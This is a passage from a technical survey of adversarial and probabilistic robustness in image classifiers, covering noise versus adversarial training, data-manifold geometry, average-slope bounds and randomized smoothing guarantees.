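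Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance from noisy copies of images to the nearest error for five networks. The distances were already close to the theoretical maximum for the networks' error rates. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had increased this distance mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

### Targets between the mean and the maximum

The average loss over random perturbations misses rare failures, and one remedy is to give large losses more weight. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) does this with the q-norm of the loss around each input, which is computed by raising the loss to the power q, averaging it over random perturbations, and taking the q-th root. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the maximum loss, apart from failures of probability zero.

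The q-norm can approach the maximum slowly as q grows. Suppose the loss is 1 on a millionth of the ball and 0 elsewhere. The maximum is 1, but the q-norm is 0.001 for q = 2 and reaches one half only at about q = 20. A rarer failure needs a higher power, as narrow spikes did when the penalty was an average power of the gradient. The q-norm is also difficult to estimate by sampling, because a hundred random points would almost certainly miss the failing region.

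In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object that q has no clear meaning in terms of robustness, and propose a tolerance ρ instead. An input counts as an error if the classifier misclassifies more than a share ρ of its random perturbations. For other losses, they replace the maximum with the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. They argue that a few rare perturbations account for much of the accuracy lost in worst-case training, so a classifier trained to ignore them should lose little accuracy.

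In high dimensions, tolerating even a tiny fraction of failures makes the requirement much weaker. For a linear score with equal weights and uniform noise in the l-infinity ball, withstanding every perturbation requires a margin of about 55ε‖w‖₂ from the threshold. Withstanding 99% of them requires only about 1.3ε‖w‖₂, and withstanding all but one in a million requires about 2.7ε‖w‖₂, which is 95% less than the worst-case margin. This helps explain why Robey and colleagues can prove that, in certain high-dimensional settings, meeting their target requires no loss of ordinary accuracy, while meeting the adversarial one does.

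In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) examined the decision boundary and found a flaw in the original definition. The definition scores an input only by its random neighbours, so a classifier can get the input itself wrong and still have zero loss there. This happens if a thin spike where the classifier gives the wrong label reaches the input but fills less than a fraction ρ of the ball around it.

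Their correction counts an input as an error if the classifier misclassifies the input itself or more than a share ρ of its neighbours. The resulting risk is the ordinary risk plus a probabilistic perimeter, just as adversarial risk is the ordinary risk plus a nonlocal perimeter.

The corrected target still allows rare errors near an input that the classifier gets right. Wrong labels make up less than about 10⁻¹⁴ of each ball for the spiked classifier on the unit cube, so it would pass at any tolerance above that, even though no input in the cube is stable at epsilon = 0.1.

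Training methods usually replace the abrupt cut-off at ρ with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction ρ of perturbations with the highest loss. With two classes and losses of 0 or 1, an input's CVaR rises in proportion to its failure rate until it reaches its maximum at ρ. Bungert and colleagues prove that this version always has an optimal classifier. For the abrupt cut-off, they could prove this only by allowing fractional labels.

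### Adversarial and noise training compared

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. It measured accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. In most cases, adversarial training improved both, while training on random noise left accuracy under strong attacks near zero.

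The table gives their results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly from the l-infinity ball. All values are percentages. AT-PR is a hybrid that runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it. PRBench computes probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so the last column multiplies it by clean accuracy.

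| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Probabilistic robustness at 8/255 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.12 | Correct with and without noise at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 66.4 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 61.4 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 82.4 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 79.5 |

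The noise-trained network withstood 99.12% of random perturbations at 8/255, yet AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image the network classified correctly. Changing the architecture doesn't remove this gap. An ordinarily trained large vision transformer had 99.3% probabilistic robustness at the same radius but also had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training's gain in probabilistic robustness comes with a large loss of clean accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as free. Across all test images, the noise-trained network was correct both with and without noise in 93.3% of cases at 8/255, compared with 83.5% for PGD training. PGD training did better only with larger noise, and even at 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise reached 79.6%, almost the same as PGD training. Noise training was also faster, taking 3 seconds per epoch instead of 30.

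The CVaR network's accuracy was 33.45% under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimizes a different objective. Testing with PGD alone would have made the network appear to have substantial worst-case robustness.

PRBench can miss failures when it estimates probabilistic robustness because it tests only 100 random perturbations per image. An image that fails under 3% of perturbations will pass all 100 about one time in twenty. Zhang and colleagues also recomputed the results of Robey and colleagues because they suspect that the released code counted images the network already got wrong without noise.

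A training method can raise probabilistic robustness while lowering worst-case robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates perturbations by mixing random noise with steps that increase the loss, and gives the examples with the highest losses slightly less weight. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, probabilistic robustness at a noise scale of 0.2 was 80.62%, compared with 77.03% for PGD training, but accuracy under PGD was 32.53%, compared with 45.80%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same.

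They motivate the method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, based on how far apart two distributions are. Its terms simplify to the average loss under Gaussian noise. Whenever a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one, the usual cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69, so the failure probability is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. Optimising the bound exactly would therefore amount to ordinary noise training.

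The practical algorithm instead makes the weights almost equal, which brings it much closer to adversarial training. In the paper's illustrative setting, a loss of 10 reduces an example's weight by only 1%. Without any weighting, probabilistic robustness was still 79.81%, so most of the gain over PGD training in this experiment seems to come from how the method generates perturbations.

### Which risk matters in practice

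The argument for targeting random perturbations is that many systems face no attacker. Camera sensor noise, for example, is not aimed at a network's weakest direction, and an operator may only need failures to be rare enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call probabilistic robustness the more practical measure for this reason. Based on the CIFAR-10 figures above, such an operator would lose about ten points of clean accuracy under a worst-case requirement, to prevent failures that might never occur.

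If someone wants the network to fail, the rarity of failures is little protection, because an attacker can search for one. The attacker doesn't need full control either, since the worst step within 1% of the directions is only about ten times longer than the worst step overall. Ford and colleagues add that errors in random noise are themselves a security failure, because an attacker who isn't restricted to tiny changes can submit noisy images until the network gets one wrong.

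Even without an attacker, a failure probability measured under random noise is relevant only to the extent that the noise resembles the changes a classifier meets in use. Independent noise on every pixel is a poor model of weather or lighting, which change many pixels together. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, Ford and colleagues measured 86% accuracy for an ordinary network, 55% for an adversarially trained one and 19% for one trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

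## Does smoothness along the data manifold control steps off it?

Smoothness along the data manifold does not limit how much a score changes in steps off it. This is a serious gap for images, because almost every direction in the epsilon-ball leads off the manifold. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that many of the points at which a robust classifier must be correct may not be natural inputs.

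### What a constant score guarantees

Jin and Rinard's perfect-smoothness argument relies on the fact that a score whose smoothness integral is zero is constant on each connected piece of the manifold. A perturbation that keeps an input on its own piece therefore cannot change the label, but one that moves it to another piece can. The argument doesn't cover points off the manifold, because the integral doesn't include them.

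If the manifold is connected, a perfectly smooth score gives every natural input the same label, which is stable along the manifold but useless. The argument therefore matters only when the classes lie on separate pieces of the manifold.

To see what happens to labels, take the earlier example of data on the line x₂ = 0 in a plane, and put one class at x₁ = 1 and the other at x₁ = −1. The score is now x₁ + Kx₂, with a threshold at zero. For every K, the tangential gradient is still 1 and the classifier is correct. But the distance from either class to the decision boundary is

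1/√(1 + K²),

which is 1 when K is 0, about 0.1 when K is 10, and 0.001 when K is 1,000.

This score becomes perfectly smooth if the classes are spread over two segments, from 0.5 to 1.5 and from −1.5 to −0.5, and x₁ is replaced with a function that equals 1 on the right segment and −1 on the left. The smoothness integral is then zero for every K, but a vertical step slightly longer than 1/K changes the label of every input. So the claim that perfect smoothness gives perfect stability is false for steps that leave the manifold.

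A small perturbation can reach the decision boundary even if the score has a gentle slope in each off-manifold direction, provided there are many such directions. For example, if the score is x₁ plus the sum of 3,000 off-manifold coordinates, a point on the manifold with x₁ = 1 reaches the boundary at zero with an l-infinity step of 1/3,001, about a hundredth of 8/255. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) similarly shows that off-manifold adversarial perturbations can become arbitrarily small in the l-infinity norm as the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions grows.

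*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders et al., 2020), which shows how to manipulate gradient-based explanations of a network's decisions, includes a theorem that extends the example to curved manifolds. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates the theorem. For any smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and any choice of off-manifold slopes that are gradients of some function, there is a function that is zero everywhere on the surface and has those slopes there. Adding this function to a score changes no output on the manifold.

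*How to track your tangent space* also stresses that the off-manifold slopes of trained networks are not arbitrary, because the network's capacity, the optimisation process and any explicit penalties constrain them. The theorem shows that smoothness along the manifold does not by itself guarantee gentle slopes off it, but finding out how steep they are in real networks requires measuring them.

### Whether the classes leave room for a stable score

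A perfectly smooth score can also be stable if the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 classes are separated, and the l-infinity distances in the table show that the classes in three other data sets are too. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Data set | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Usual attack radius |
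|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius. The figures exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, which in SVHN amounted to three of 73,257 images.

Let r be half the smallest distance between two classes A and B, and define a score as

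(distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2r.

Yang and colleagues use this score to prove that separated classes always admit a classifier that is both accurate and stable. If we cap the score at 1 and −1, it equals 1 on class A and −1 on class B, so it is perfectly smooth on the data. It changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, so no step shorter than r from a data point can change the label. The steep scores of the previous example can have the same values on the data, and the smoothness integral is zero for both those scores and this one.

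The theorem requires every possible image of one class to be far from every possible image of the other, but the measurements cover only a sample of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain almost none.

A more serious limitation is that training may fail to find a stable classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a robust classifier may not be learnable even if one exists and ordinary training generalises well. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives an example with data in k clusters and a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Some network of this type is stable at a radius of order √d, where d is the input dimension, but gradient descent converges to one whose radius is smaller by a factor of order √k.

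### Where adversarial examples lie

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They built a data set with a known manifold from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked classifiers with PGD at an l-infinity radius of 0.3, then looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold near each image by the subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours and found the same pattern.

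Finding that an attack is perpendicular to the manifold is, alone, weak evidence that attacks favour off-manifold directions. The letters have six continuous transformation parameters and 784 pixels, so a random direction typically has only about 9% of its length along the manifold. A perturbation will therefore look nearly perpendicular unless it is deliberately aligned with the manifold. A penalty on tangential slopes also misses almost all of a typical perturbation for the same reason.

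Stutz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples on the manifold, by changing the transformation parameters instead of the pixels. For real images, they trained a generative network for each class and perturbed its inputs. They found on-manifold adversarial examples, but these were considerably harder to find than ordinary ones. The on-manifold examples changed the image recognisably, for instance by removing the tail of a handwritten 8, whereas the ordinary perturbations looked like noise.

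As Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to as many as 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except with adversarial training. Improving stability on the manifold therefore did almost nothing to improve it off the manifold. The evidence is strongest for the synthetic letters, because for the other datasets the generative networks only approximate the true manifold. Many of the on-manifold examples for photographs of faces were unrealistic.

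Random perturbations show a milder version of the same contrast. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) compared perturbations of equal energy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Those within the image subspace typically reduced accuracy more slowly than those that left it. However, a linear subspace only roughly approximates a curved manifold, and the effect of random noise is a poor estimate of the effect of the worst-case perturbation.

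### Why ordinary training leaves steep slopes

When data lie on a flat manifold, the network's random initial weights are one source of steep slopes off the manifold. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyses a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the first layer of weights. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a linear combination of training inputs. If all inputs lie in a linear subspace, the change does too, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace stays at its random initial value.

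Let ℓ be the number of off-manifold dimensions, and suppose that k of the m hidden units are active at an input. With standard initialisation, the off-manifold part of the gradient then has an l2 length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability close to 1 when ℓ is large. For a rough idea of its size, 216 linear directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images. If the images lay exactly in the subspace of those directions, ℓ would be 2,856. With half the units active, the bound is about 0.48. An image with a score of 1 would then be about 2 from the boundary or closer, if the score were linear over that distance.

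A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that a short step will change the label, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a short step that does. Its direction is the same for all inputs with the same predicted label, and its length is at most proportional to the score. The proof requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of hidden units, which they consider a limitation of their technique. In the CIFAR-10 illustration, the proof would cover networks with at most eight hidden units.

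The explanation suggests reducing the untrained weights, either by starting with smaller weights or by using weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the untrained part by a constant factor at every step, but this can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the weight decay of 0.0005 that Jin and Rinard use, it takes about 87,000 steps by their bound to bring the off-manifold gradient below 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Weight decay acts on the score in the whole input space, so it serves the same purpose as the older penalty that Belkin and colleagues kept alongside the tangential one.

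Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Smaller weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for perturbations perpendicular to the subspace and for unrestricted ones, but barely changed it for perturbations within the subspace. In this setting, at least, the off-manifold slopes made the network unstable.

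Whether the result extends to curved manifolds is an open problem. A curved 20-dimensional surface can span many more than 20 linear directions, in which case training changes every part of the weights at least a little. Real images also vary slightly in every direction, so training on them adjusts the weights in every direction, though perhaps slowly in some.

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) studies this slower learning, and uses "off-manifold" for directions in which the data vary little. If the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, the best classifier has to use the low-variance ones. In the paper's example, wing size varies a lot but overlaps between birds and insects, so a classifier also needs a feature such as the presence of a beak. Training converges much more slowly in the low-variance directions, and typically stops with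 a boundary closer to the data than necessary. A penalty that flattened the score in all the low-variance directions would also remove information the classifier needs.

According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), training first brings the decision boundary very close to the whole image manifold, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. Steep slopes in the classifier's score, roughly perpendicular to the manifold, make this easier because a small dimple can change the score a lot.

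### Recent measurements and objections

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions in the space that these perturbations span. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets.

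If the image manifold has about 20 dimensions, at least 30 of the 50 dimensions allow steps entirely off it. The measurements are therefore consistent with a boundary that runs close to the manifold, though Paiton and colleagues did not measure the manifold itself. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. The training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

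Salvatore and colleagues examined the regions that networks confidently assign to a class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to produce images that spread over fewer dimensions, but the number was still about 250 for the most robust networks.

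Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot become robust unless these regions shrink to far fewer dimensions. The way they sampled the regions weakens that inference. The samples start as random noise, which already spreads almost evenly over all dimensions. A small change is enough to make an unstable network confident, so its samples remain mostly noise, and some of the correlation may come from these starting points. In their simplified geometric model, a random point is also about 7 away from a full-dimensional region, four times the longest l2 step that an l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows.

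The manifold account cannot fully explain adversarial examples, since Stutz and colleagues found some on the manifold. However, those examples behaved like ordinary test errors and became rarer with more data. Adversarial examples off the manifold are a harder problem for a tangential penalty.

Another objection is that natural images may not form a manifold. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) cautions that machine learning uses the word loosely. Sensor noise, for example, moves photographs in every pixel direction, so real images presumably fill a thin layer around any such manifold. If a score were exactly constant throughout that layer, steps too short to leave the layer would not change the score, but longer steps still could.

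### Sampling from a band around the manifold

Jin and Rinard recognise that smoothness on the manifold does not yield epsilon-stability. They propose making the score smooth on a band of all points within epsilon of the manifold, which contains the epsilon-ball around every natural input. In the example on the line, the squared gradient of x₁ + Kx₂ is 1 + K² throughout the band. A penalty on the band therefore rises from 1 to 101 as K goes from 0 to 10, while the tangential penalty stays at 1.

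The perfect-smoothness argument works on the band. Each epsilon-ball is connected, so a score that is constant on every connected piece of the band is constant on every ball. Every natural input is therefore epsilon-stable. The classifier can still be accurate if the bands around different classes don't touch, which requires the classes to be more than 2 × epsilon apart. The distances Yang and colleagues measured meet this condition, at least for the sampled images.

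The argument still holds only if the penalty is exactly zero. The band has as many dimensions as the input space, so narrow spikes again add almost nothing to an average squared gradient. A small penalty on the band makes steep slopes rare near the data but does not rule them out.

Jin and Rinard sample from the band by adding several random perturbations, each shorter than ε, to every training input. They build the graph Laplacian from the perturbed points, with weights that decay as exp(−distance²/s). They state in Proposition 5.1 that if ε² < s, this Laplacian and the one built from the original points converge to the same operator as the number of inputs grows.

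The original Laplacian recovers the tangential smoothness integral only if s goes to zero. Jin and Rinard note in their appendix that epsilon must then also go to zero, so in the limit the samples come from the unperturbed manifold. The convergence result therefore shows that the estimate of tangential smoothness still converges under resampling, but it gives no control over steps of a fixed size off the manifold, which the band was introduced to provide.

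The condition ε² < s also appears too weak for the two limits to agree. In the example on the line, suppose we perturb the points vertically by random amounts of up to ε and keep ε² at a tenth of s. For K = 10, the graph sum is then roughly 13 times as large as without perturbations, however small s becomes. The extra amount comes from the off-manifold slope and disappears only if ε²/s goes to zero. So the perturbations can capture the off-manifold slope only by changing the limit.

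In their experiments, Jin and Rinard train with perturbations of up to 8/255, so their regulariser does respond to slopes off the manifold. Any stability it produces comes from that fixed perturbation limit, and the convergence result doesn't explain it.

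## When does an average bound guarantee stability at most inputs?

A classifier with a small average squared gradient can still have narrow spikes, both along the data manifold and in a band around it. An average bound does guarantee stability at most inputs if each term in the average is the worst case around one input. Another remedy is to smooth the classifier with random noise before using it. Two papers from November 2026 combine smoothing with an average gradient bound and prove strong guarantees for Gaussian data. All distances in this section are l2 distances.

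### Averaging worst-case slopes

Ashlagi and colleagues define the slope of a score at x as its largest difference quotient from x:

Λ(x) = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / |x − x′| over all x′ other than x.

This slope covers points at every distance from x, unlike a gradient. If the slope at x is below 10, a step of length 0.03 from x can change the score by at most 0.3.

Markov's inequality turns an average slope into a guarantee for most inputs. Because slopes are non-negative, an average of L means that at most a share t of inputs have a slope of L/t or more. For example, if the average slope is 0.5, at most 5% of inputs have a slope of 10 or more, and at epsilon = 0.03 the score moves by at most 0.3 at the rest. In general, the share of inputs where the score isn't epsilon-delta stable is at most L × epsilon/delta. This holds for any epsilon, data distribution and number of dimensions.

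To keep its label, an input also needs a score far enough from the threshold. In this example, if 10% of inputs have scores within 0.3 of the threshold, at most 15% have unstable labels.

The spiked score on the unit cube shows how much the choice of slope matters. Its average gradient norm is almost zero, but every input is so close to the tip of a spike that the worst-case slope is at least 10 everywhere. Markov's inequality, applied to this worst-case slope, correctly gives no guarantee at epsilon = 0.1.

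The average slope can be infinite even when a classifier is stable at most inputs. Suppose inputs fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. The slope at x is 1 divided by the distance from x to 0.5, and its average is infinite, although only 2% of inputs lie within 0.01 of the jump. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore also use a "weak mean", the largest value of t × P(slope ≥ t) over all t, which is 2 in this example. Markov's bound still holds with the weak mean in place of the average. At epsilon = 0.01 it gives 2%, exactly the share of inputs within that distance of the jump.

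If the score is the label itself, 0 or 1, its slope at an input is at least 1/epsilon exactly when the input lies within epsilon of a point with the other label. The boundary mass at epsilon is the probability of drawing such an input, so the weak mean is the smallest K for which the boundary mass is at most K × epsilon at every epsilon.

Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023) handle jumps differently in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, dividing the change in score by the distance raised to a power β between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, the jump at 0.5 has a finite average slope of about 2.8. But the resulting guarantee is weaker for small steps. At epsilon = 0.01, it guarantees only that at most 28% of inputs are unstable, while the true figure is 2%.

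Both papers aim to reduce the number of examples needed for learning, and stability is a by-product. Learning a function with Lipschitz constant L in d dimensions takes on the order of Lᵈ examples, and both papers replace L with the average slope. Ashlagi and colleagues note that known results of this kind no longer hold if one instead averages the local derivative over a general distribution. For example, when the data consist of scattered points, a score can be flat at each point and change by any amount between them.

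The number of examples needed still grows exponentially with the dimension. For β = 1, the error bound of Hanneke and colleagues shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)) for n examples in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that this rate is nearly optimal when the labels contain no noise. In 20 dimensions, n^(−1/(d+1)) is 0.60 for 50,000 examples and reaches 0.1 only at 10²¹ examples.

Measuring the slope of a trained network is also hard. Computing Λ(x) at each input x requires searching over all other inputs, which is at least as hard as the search for adversarial examples that a smoothness penalty was meant to avoid.

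### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, the vote mentioned earlier, runs the original classifier on many copies of x, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate, and returns the most common label. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes a fragile classifier as having many tiny islands where its label changes. An attacker can push an input into one of them, but they contain too little probability to affect a vote. With σ = 0.01, for example, voting removes every spike from the spiked classifier.

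Let q(x) be the share of noisy copies that get label A, and let Φ⁻¹ again be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then Φ⁻¹(q(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier.

Suppose the boundary is flat. At a point in region A at distance r from the boundary, the vote q for A is Φ(r/σ), so Φ⁻¹(q) is r/σ, which falls by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance towards the boundary.

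When x moves a distance s, its noisy copies move with it. Among all regions that start with the same vote, the one that loses most contains the points that the move makes least likely relative to before. This change in likelihood depends only on a point's position along the direction of the move, so these points form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A vote that starts at Φ(u) therefore falls at worst to Φ(u − s/σ).

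If A gets 90% of the votes and σ = 0.25, then u = 1.28, and A keeps its majority for every step shorter than 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Using the raw vote share instead guarantees only 0.25, because its Lipschitz constant can be as high as 0.4/σ, or 1.6 here. With 99% of the votes, the guaranteed distance is 0.58 using u and 0.31 using the raw vote share.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to the original classifier's nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. When applied to the vote, the formula gives a guarantee rather than just a prediction.

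An average over random perturbations can bound the worst case for most inputs. The flip rate at x is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets a different label from x. If the flip rate averages 1% over the data, then by Markov's inequality at most 10% of inputs have a flip rate of 10% or more. For the remaining inputs, at least 90% of the data, the vote over noisy copies agrees with the original label and is stable under perturbations of size up to 0.32.

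The guarantee is hard to obtain for l-infinity perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, which at 8/255 can have an l2 length of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, a guarantee at that distance allows fewer than about two dissenting votes in a trillion. Raising σ to 1.36 lowers the required share of votes to 90%, but σ then exceeds the whole range of a pixel value, so few classifiers would still recognise the image.

### Correcting isolated points

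In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) use a more selective correction. They change an input's label only if the input is isolated, meaning that its flip rate is above a high threshold.

Suppose that x has label A and a flip rate below 10%, that the threshold for isolation is 80%, and that σ is at least 2.3 times epsilon. The vote for A is then above 90% at x, and by the Lipschitz bound on the vote it is above 80% throughout the epsilon-ball around x. Any point in the ball with label B disagrees with more than 80% of its noisy copies, so the correction changes its label to A. Points with label A disagree with fewer than 20% of their noisy copies and keep their label, so the whole ball ends up with label A.

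By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs without this protection is at most ten times the average flip rate. The average flip rate therefore controls the boundary mass after the correction, and the share of isolated inputs controls how many labels change.

Lange and Vasilyan needed the correction to learn half-spaces. The fastest known method fits a polynomial to the labels and applies a threshold to it. The resulting classifier is nearly as accurate as the best half-space, but its decision boundary can be far longer. Their example is a product of many coordinates, which changes sign whenever one coordinate does. With 100 coordinates and standard Gaussian data, about 55% of inputs lie within 0.01 of a sign change, compared with 0.8% for a half-space through the centre.

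The method limits the average flip rate and the share of isolated points while fitting the polynomial, then corrects the result. If τ is the tolerance for extra errors, the final classifier's error exceeds that of the best half-space by at most a constant times τ, and its boundary mass is at most a constant times epsilon + τ. The running time is d^(1/τ²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, the same as for polynomial fitting without a stability guarantee.

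Half-spaces suit this correction because at least half of the noisy copies of any input stay on its side of the boundary, so no point is isolated. Other simple classifiers do have isolated points. For example, if class A is a band a hundredth of epsilon wide, noise almost always moves a point out of the band, and the correction erases the band. Lange and colleagues regard this as an inherent obstacle to extending the method beyond half-spaces.

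### From a small average excess to a Lipschitz score

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, start from an average of squared gradients, the kind of bound that fails on its own. Their inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. They fit a polynomial p to the labels while keeping the following average small:

Γ = average of (‖∇p(x)‖ − 1)²,

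counting only inputs where the gradient norm exceeds 1. Unlike the smoothness integral of Belkin and colleagues, Γ does not penalise slopes of 1 or less.

We next smooth p by defining P(x) as the average of p(ρx + σz), where z is standard Gaussian noise and ρ = √(1 − σ²). Multiplying x by ρ before adding the noise gives noisy copies of random inputs the same standard Gaussian distribution as the inputs. If E(y) is the average excess of p's gradient norm over 1 among the noisy copies of y, then the slope of P at y is at most ρ(1 + E(y)), which is at most 1 wherever E(y) is at most 1/ρ − 1.

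This still leaves a separate condition for every y. The Harnack inequality replaces all of them with one condition at x:

E(y) ≤ √E₂(x) × exp(ρ²|x − y|² / 2σ²),

where E₂(x) is the average squared excess among the noisy copies of x. It holds because the noisy copies of x and y come from overlapping Gaussian clouds. One can write the average around y as an average around x in which each point has a weight, the ratio of the two densities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square excess around x times the root mean square weight, which is the exponential factor. If a steep region near y is large enough to matter after smoothing, it also raises the average around x.

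The factor grows quickly with distance, but distant points don't matter if the score is bounded. Lange and colleagues clip P to lie between −B and B. Two clipped scores then differ by at most 2B, so points further than 2B from x automatically satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If E₂(x) is small enough, P has a slope of at most 1 throughout the ball of radius 2B around x. The clipped score then changes by at most |x − y| between x and any other point y, so its worst-case slope at x, as Ashlagi and colleagues define it, is at most 1.

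How many inputs satisfy the condition again follows from Markov's inequality. The average of E₂ over the data is exactly Γ, so the share of exceptions is at most C × Γ, with

C = exp(4B²ρ²/σ²) / (1/ρ − 1)².

The constant C doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows very rapidly as the amount of smoothing, σ, decreases. With B = 1 and σ = 0.8, C is about 21, so Γ = 0.001 allows exceptions at no more than about 2.1% of inputs. With σ = 0.31, C is about 10¹⁹, so Γ must be about 10⁻²¹ to keep the exceptions to 1%.

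Such small values are possible because smooth functions are very close to polynomials. For a smoothed target with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the Γ of its polynomial approximation shrinks exponentially as the degree rises. At σ = 0.31, the bound on Γ reaches 10⁻²¹ at a degree of about 480. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, a general polynomial of that degree has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ coefficients.

At the inputs that satisfy the condition, the clipped score q also agrees with a single function that is Lipschitz everywhere:

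h(x) = inf (q(y) + |x − y|) over all y.

For each fixed y, the expression changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, so its infimum over y does too. Choosing y = x shows that h(x) ≤ q(x), and where the condition holds, no other y gives a lower value.

Computing h would require searching the whole space, so the algorithm uses the inequality behind randomized smoothing. For each level a, it finds the share of noisy copies of x that score at most a. If that share is below one half, it adds a penalty proportional to −Φ⁻¹ of the share. It returns the smallest sum of level and penalty over all levels. Each sum has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as a function of x, and so does their minimum. If q is already Lipschitz, the result is the median score of the noisy copies.

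The algorithm estimates these shares from a fixed set of noise vectors, which can reintroduce small steep steps, so it then smooths the score once more and rescales it slightly to remove them. With high probability, the final score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the guarantee covers every input. For a target with Lipschitz constant λ ≥ 1 and an average error of τ, the running time is d + 1 raised to a power polynomial in λ/τ. Lange and colleagues know of no earlier method for this problem that runs in less than exponential time in d.

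### Classifiers with a coordinate for distance

A Lipschitz score is a poor target for a classifier because labels switch abruptly, and a score that changes gradually can't match them closely. In their paper on classifiers, Lange and colleagues bound the boundary mass instead. They compare their method with all classifiers whose boundary mass is at most K × epsilon at every epsilon, the weak-mean condition above. K is a constant for half-spaces and balls. It grows like √(log m) for intersections of m half-spaces, and at most like d^(1/4) for convex sets in d dimensions.

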